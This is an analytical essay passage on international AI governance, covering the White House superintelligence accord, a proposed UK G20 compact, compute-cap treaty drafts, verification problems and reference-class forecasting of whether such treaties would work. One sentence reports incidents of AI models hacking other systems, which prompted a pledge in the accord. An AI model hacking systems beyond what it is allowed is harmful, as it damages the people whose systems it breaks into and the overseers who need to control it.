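Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member, so none of those three has been made.

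### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They should also make sure their models don't hack other systems, a promise that followed several incidents of models doing so.

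The accord is not a treaty, because no other state took part and it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start," while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as sufficient (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord sets no limit on what the companies may build, and some of the measures it includes already existed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) had noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reported testing their models for some dangerous capabilities. The outside audits and board committees may change company behavior more, but measuring their effect would require knowing which companies were already planning them.

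Britain wants an agreement between governments. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact." It proposes four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
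- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement proposes no cap on training and no penalty. It would require reporting and outside checks, which resemble the transparency and oversight mechanisms in Hoffman's analysis. The analysis found that neither mechanism was associated with better results, but this is weak evidence against the compact because the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit.

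### Proposals to cap training

AI systems trained with more arithmetic operations tend to be more capable, so many proposals limit the number of operations used in training. Scholefield and her co-authors found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Under their own conditional proposal, developers training systems above a threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order them to pause.

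*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from a new international agency. Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that the agency monitors. They would deny such chips to states outside the treaty.

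*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends that a cap last for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set conditions for raising it. A member could withdraw before the period ends in extraordinary circumstances. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed.

### A training cap compared with earlier treaties

| Feature | Training cap | Closest treaties studied |
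|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two, about 33 or nearly all states, depending on the proposal | INF Treaty; Montreal Protocol |
| Regulated actors | Mostly private companies | Montreal Protocol |
| Visibility | Large sites are visible, but what they compute is not | INF Treaty |
| Gain from cheating | Possibly very large | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Technical change | Very fast | None is close |
| Penalties | Loss of access to chips, or only a loss of reputation | Montreal Protocol; Article VIII |
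| Exit | Four months' notice in Finke's proposal | Mine Ban Treaty |

A deal between only the United States and China would fall outside Hoffman's pooled sample, which excluded treaties with two parties. The closest precedents would be the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, which have no comparison group. Adding Britain would bring the deal within the sample's definition, but an average of treaties on shipping, torture and war would be little better as a guide to it.

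The Montreal Protocol worked by making governments regulate private firms, as an AI agreement would. By measuring the air, scientists could detect production that the Protocol banned, but they could not detect banned AI training this way. Under either kind of agreement, the restricted activity could move to countries outside the treaty. Denying chips to those countries would limit this for AI as long as treaty members controlled the supply.

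**Visibility.** Supporters of caps point out that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable," a phrase Scholefield and her co-authors quote. That describes the chips better than their use. At full rated speed, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Satellites could detect the building but not what it had computed. A run 100 times larger would take about 12 days, which would give monitors a better chance of catching it, but still far less time than the years it took to build a warship.

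Small sites are also a problem. The draft leaves sixteen H100s unmonitored. At full speed, they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about ten weeks to reach the lower limit on further training of an existing model. Anyone with a copy of a capable model could break the lower limit without a large data center.

Monitors would therefore need to know what chips are doing, which raises the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Under the draft treaty, developers seeking approval would hand over all their training code and let the agency's staff examine their data. A government that uses the same chips for military work may well refuse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Vaynman and Volpe found that arms control agreements were rarest for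 technologies like this.

**Gain from cheating.** In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state would gain 40 (*G*) from the banned weapon and lose 10 (*S*) by being caught, so its rival had to detect 22 percent of failed attempts. If *G* is 80, the rival must detect 67 percent, and if it is 120, even perfect monitoring is not enough. But fear of a race to build dangerous AI would also raise *S*. If *S* and *G* both double, the required rate is only 28 percent.

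The effect of an AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on what governments believe about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill everyone. A government that agreed with them would see nothing to gain from cheating, and might hold back from building it even without a treaty if it could be sure that its rivals would too. The treaty's effect would then come mostly from inspections that gave each side that assurance. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting military dominance would be much harder to restrain.

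**Technical change.** Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over three years. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and her co-authors would therefore revise the threshold every couple of months. The draft treaty lets the head of the agency change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it.

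Treaties have rarely worked as fast as AI changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules from 1997 largely still hold, while AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, long enough for at least three such cycles. The Montreal Protocol's members tightened it repeatedly, but over decades.

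Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an AI agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Article VIII of the IMF agreement relies on much the same motive, and the evidence suggests that it restrains governments somewhat. But Article VIII covers restrictions on payments, which investors can usually see. Reputation works less well when a violation is hidden, or when the violator expects to need its partners less afterward. Finke notes that states with advanced AI may not gain much from continued trade with states without it.

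Some researchers propose a stronger arrangement, in which members hold keys that let them shut down each other's AI infrastructure. None of the treaties in the statistical studies gave members anything like that power, so the studies are little help in judging the proposal.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. If an outsider started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. But such short notice also gives members little warning when a rival inside the treaty decides to leave. Countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to make or buy new mines because they had destroyed their old ones, whereas a country that left a training cap would still have its chips and could start a large training run as soon as the notice expired.

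### Security treaty or trade treaty?

Skeptics can reasonably argue that a training cap would be a security treaty with high stakes and weak penalties, especially if it relied on reputation. Researchers have found no measurable benefit from security treaties on average, but that pooled result rests on only a few treaties, and the most clearly negative results concerned human rights. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that a cap belongs to the kind of treaty with the poorest record. Skeptics have better evidence in Coe and Vaynman's account of why rivals seldom agree to limits, and in how quickly a member could break a training cap.

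Supporters can answer that few organizations are able to train frontier systems. Because these systems are so large, a violation would also probably be a deliberate policy rather than the work of a few undisciplined employees, as may often be the case in war. This is an advantage over treaties that try to control every soldier or police officer. It applies best to the largest training runs and less well to the further training of models that many people already have.

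Supporters may also hope that offering members chips, market access or a share of AI's profits would give an AI agreement some of the success of trade agreements. The Montreal Protocol shows that access to trade can help persuade countries to join a treaty with another purpose. But nobody tested whether adding trade benefits to a security treaty would make it work, so the pooled results for trade agreements don't show that it would.

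*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on future AI agreements, lists enforcing promises to share benefits over time among the main hurdles. A country might stop developing frontier AI in return for a share of the leader's profits. Five years later, it may be too far behind to resume, and the leader could reduce the payments. This is the same problem as the obsolescing bargain in foreign investment. Investment treaties use arbitration to address it, but an arbitrator would have little power over a state with a decisive lead in AI.

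### How writers on AI use the treaty record

Writers on AI governance often borrow clauses from earlier treaties. The draft treaty cites START, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and the Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships to be scrapped. These examples show that rivals can agree to exact numerical limits, but not how many weapons they would have built without a treaty.

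The draft also notes that people generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched comparison supports this view, though about half of the earlier statistical studies did not clearly support it. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because the treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons and mostly restrained countries that had none, while a training cap would restrict the leaders in AI most.

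The draft also sets a much stricter standard, because it compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty that worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have a large effect and still fail to prevent the disaster it was written for.

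Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed strongly in the danger, and quotes President Kennedy on the threat of nuclear war. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so Kennedy's fears are poor evidence that a leading power would open its own most valuable facilities to inspectors. The INF Treaty's inspections of American and Soviet missile plants would be better evidence.

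Finke also reports that a four-month notice period would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. This comparison shows what governments have been willing to sign, but not whether four months is long enough to keep an agreement stable, and Finke bases the recommendation on construction times instead.

Scholefield and her co-authors look for precedents in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order required developers to report training above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. A Californian bill would have used the same threshold as the order, but the governor vetoed it. Regulators can evidently write such thresholds into law, but these rules called for reports and precautions, while the draft treaty would ban the training.

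Andersson Sundén and colleagues are more explicit about where the comparison with arms control fails. Besides civilian use and speed, they cite staffing as a problem. International weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that trained good staff could soon lose them to the companies it inspected.

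*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a mechanism with no real precedent. States would build their AI agents to refuse any instruction that breaks a designated treaty, so that compliance would not depend on officials' goodwill. This might help with agreements on how states use AI, such as a ban on cyberattacks against hospitals. It would help less with a cap on AI training, because a government that wanted to cheat could give the work to people or to agents without the restriction. Other states would still need a way to check which agents that government was running.

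## What probability should a forecaster take from this record?

An official deciding whether to spend years negotiating an AI agreement needs an estimate of the chance that it would work. One way to get one is reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster picks a group of similar past cases (the reference class), finds how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate), and adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case.

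The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the idea with a team he had joined to write a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in about two years, but the work took eight. One of them knew that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, yet he had not used this in his own estimate.

Reference class forecasting has a good record with projects of this kind. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, after a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the most common traditional methods on data from real projects and found that it predicted both cost and time best.

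Treaties are a harder subject. A finished bridge has a known final cost, but whether a past treaty "worked" is itself an uncertain estimate.

The main difficulty is that one case belongs to many reference classes. A cap on AI training is a security treaty, a deal between rivals and a rule about technology with civilian uses, and each description suggests different precedents. Kahneman's advice, quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), was to choose several classes and think harder if their statistics differ, and for AI they differ a great deal.

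### Reaching an agreement and keeping to it

Studies of treaties begin with treaties that exist. They can help estimate whether an AI agreement would constrain development once in force, but not whether governments will ever conclude one. The chance of both is:

P(in force and constrains) = P(in force) × P(constrains, if in force)

If there is a 10 percent chance that Washington and Beijing sign a treaty, and a 40 percent chance that a signed treaty would bind them, the chance of both is 4 percent. Someone who expects them never to sign could still think that a signed treaty would bind them.

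Most published forecasts concern only the first chance. In mid-2026, 144 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9 percent. They made this forecast before the White House accord and the British plan for a compact, though neither would cap training.

Forecasts for a broader kind of treaty are higher but have fallen. The table gives the estimated chance that both countries will sign any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Both rows come from Metaculus, the first from *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* and the second from *Forecasting AI Futures*.

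| Date of forecast | Signed before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

A treaty that only required reporting could count here, so we can learn little from these figures about the chance of a cap. On a separate question in 2025, forecasters gave a 16 percent chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty in 2030. The gap between 26 and 16 percent may reflect the risk that a government signs and never ratifies. But the gap may also be noise, because only 26 people had answered the first question and 22 the second.

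Foreign policy specialists are also pessimistic. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report on a spring 2026 survey of 362 respondents by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. More than 80 percent expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. A plurality thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement, which Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, call "a dim prospect." More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent.

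Chatham House, a research institute in London, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for September 2026, Campbell (2026) also thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely, but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

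A shock could change this, though perhaps slowly. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* cites the researcher Oliver Guest's estimate that an agreement would take about four years once policy elites in both countries became seriously alarmed. Guest gave a 70 percent chance that it could then take legal force within six months.

None of these forecasts covers the second probability, that an agreement would work if it took force. Such conditional forecasts are less well tested than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A forecast about an AI treaty's effect would be especially hard to check, because nobody can score it if no treaty takes force, and if one does, people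 will still argue about what would have happened without it.

The two chances also depend on each other. Governments can most easily agree on a treaty that requires little of them, and such a treaty would do little to constrain them. But an accident that frightened them into a demanding treaty would probably also make them keener to obey it. A forecaster therefore shouldn't estimate the second chance for an ideal treaty and multiply it by the chance of any treaty at all.

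### How much a null result should change a forecast

The three calculations that follow are illustrations. Their inputs are invented, and they are useful mainly for seeing which inputs matter.

Suppose that half of all treaties work. Suppose also that a study has a 40 percent chance of detecting a treaty that works (its power) and a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a benefit from one that doesn't. Among 200 treaties, the results would be:

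| | Study finds a benefit | Null result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 treaties that work | 40 | 60 |
| 100 treaties that don't | 5 | 95 |

Of the 155 treaties with null results, 60 work, or about 39 percent. The null result has therefore lowered the forecast modestly, from 50 percent to 39. With 80 percent power, the forecast would have fallen to 17 percent. With 10 percent power, the median that Arel-Bundock and his co-authors found in political science, it would have fallen only to 49 percent.

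The 5 percent false-positive rate is probably too low for treaty research, because it allows for chance but not for selection effects. Chaudoin and his co-authors found apparent effects of trade membership on 34 percent of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with it. With that rate and 40 percent power, a null result would lower the forecast only to 48 percent, and a favorable result would raise it only to 54 percent. A forecaster who believes that most treaty studies are this unreliable should hardly change the forecast after reading one.

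### Choosing a class and then updating

No study reports what share of treaties work, and a forecaster can't calculate it from Hoffman's pooled averages. The forecaster has to use judgment to estimate a base rate from the record.

Suppose the base rate is 20 percent, and the forecaster then learns that the new treaty provides for regular inspections. Suppose also that inspections are three times as common in treaties that work (60 percent) as in those that don't (20 percent). Among 100 treaties, 20 work, and 12 of those have inspections. Of the 80 that don't work, 16 have inspections. So 12 of the 28 treaties with inspections work, or about 43 percent.

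The same evidence leads to very different forecasts when the forecaster starts from other classes.

| Reference class | What the record shows | Illustrative base rate | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All treaties outside trade and finance | No measurable benefit on average | 20% | 43% |
| Those with enforcement mechanisms | Better average results, from at most 33 treaties with and without enforcement | 35% | 62% |
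| Those on weapons under central control | Often good compliance, uncertain effect | 60% | 82% |

Moving from the first class to the third raises the starting probability by 40 points, while the evidence about inspections raises the forecast by 22 to 27. The choice of class therefore matters more than a fairly strong piece of evidence.

Each class has a weakness. The first includes treaties on torture and children's rights, which have little in common with a limit on data centers. A cap belongs in the second only if violators would face a real penalty, and Finke assumes the penalties would be minor. The third seems closest, because training a frontier system takes a large organization. But its good record is mostly one of compliance, often with limits on weapons that rivals could monitor more safely than AI training.

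Vaynman and Volpe find that agreements are rarest for technologies with both military and civilian uses. This is evidence about whether governments will reach an agreement, but much weaker evidence about how well one would work, so it doesn't help a forecaster choose between these classes.

The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. Someone who chose the third class because AI training is under central control can't then raise the forecast again for central control. Counting two features that usually appear together causes the same problem. If inspections and penalties each independently tripled the odds of success, a treaty with both would raise a 20 percent base rate to 69 percent. But if nearly every treaty with penalties also had inspections, counting the inspections as well would add almost nothing to the forecast.

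The ratio of three is a guess. The pooled analysis found no association between oversight and better results, and inspections may matter only where someone can punish a violation. With a ratio of 1.5, the 20 percent base rate would rise only to 27 percent. A forecaster could defend a starting probability anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent that an AI agreement would produce some real restraint, and the treaty studies do little to narrow that range. The forecast should depend more on what inspectors could see and what members could do to a violator than on the average record of past treaties.

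### When every party has to comply

Some agreements fail if any important member breaks them. Suppose three parties each have an 80 percent chance of complying for as long as the agreement is needed. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three comply is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. With five parties, it is about 33 percent.

Independence is a poor assumption for rivals who watch each other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Fudan University describes a plan in which frontier laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, would pause only together and subject to verification.

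When compliance is linked in this way, the parties tend to keep or break the agreement together. If each still has an 80 percent chance of complying but they always make the same choice, all three comply 80 percent of the time. At the other extreme, if no two parties ever break the agreement in the same case, all three comply only 40 percent of the time. So even if a forecaster knows each party's chance of complying, the chance that all three comply could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

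Reciprocity can also change each party's 80 percent chance of complying. If fear of the others' response halves each party's chance of being the first to cheat, from 20 percent to 10, the chance that nobody cheats rises from 51 to 73 percent. But when deterrence fails, a single violation can end everyone's restraint. A false alarm could also end it if one government mistook a permitted training run for a banned one and resumed its own work.

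The probability also depends on how long the agreement must last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can make it safe. If the chance that all parties comply is 95 percent in any one year, and each year is independent, the chance that they comply throughout is 60 percent over ten years and 36 percent over twenty, so a treaty that needed to last twenty years would be more likely than not to fail.

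### One violation or a few months' delay

Treaty studies mostly estimate average effects, and for many problems the average is what matters. For example, if nine of ten factories stop releasing an ozone-destroying chemical, most of the damage stops.

If ten developers would each have trained a dangerous AI system and a treaty stopped nine of them, a study would report a 90 percent reduction, one of the largest effects in the literature. But *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If that is right, the tenth developer could cause the whole disaster. Conversely, a treaty that changed nothing for 190 states would have a tiny average effect, but it could still succeed if it stopped the two or three that mattered.

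This makes the average record a poor guide to whether a cap would prevent a particular system from ever being built. The record is somewhat more useful for judging whether a cap would slow development. Delay is a natural measure of its effect, since better algorithms would keep improving AI systems even under a cap.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a treaty has a 60 percent chance of causing no delay, a 30 percent chance of causing a six-month delay and a 10 percent chance of causing a five-year delay. The chance that the treaty works is 40 percent if a six-month delay counts as success, but 10 percent if success requires a delay of years. The most likely outcome is no delay, though the average delay is about eight months.

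A six-month delay could matter in a close race. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, while Metaculus forecasters expected a lead of only about two months at the start of 2027 on three measures of capability. If only one side delayed, that could reverse a two-month lead, which is one reason neither government would want to stop first. If both delayed, they would gain time without changing their relative positions.

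The value of the time would depend on what they did with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using it to solve technical safety problems and help society adapt. Six months might be enough to test a new safety method or repair a known weakness in critical software. It would help little if making superintelligence safe takes decades of research, or if developers used the time to prepare larger training runs for when the cap ended.

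The treaty record gives no base rate for a cap that lasts until the danger has passed. Finke examined eight earlier agreements or sets of agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose.
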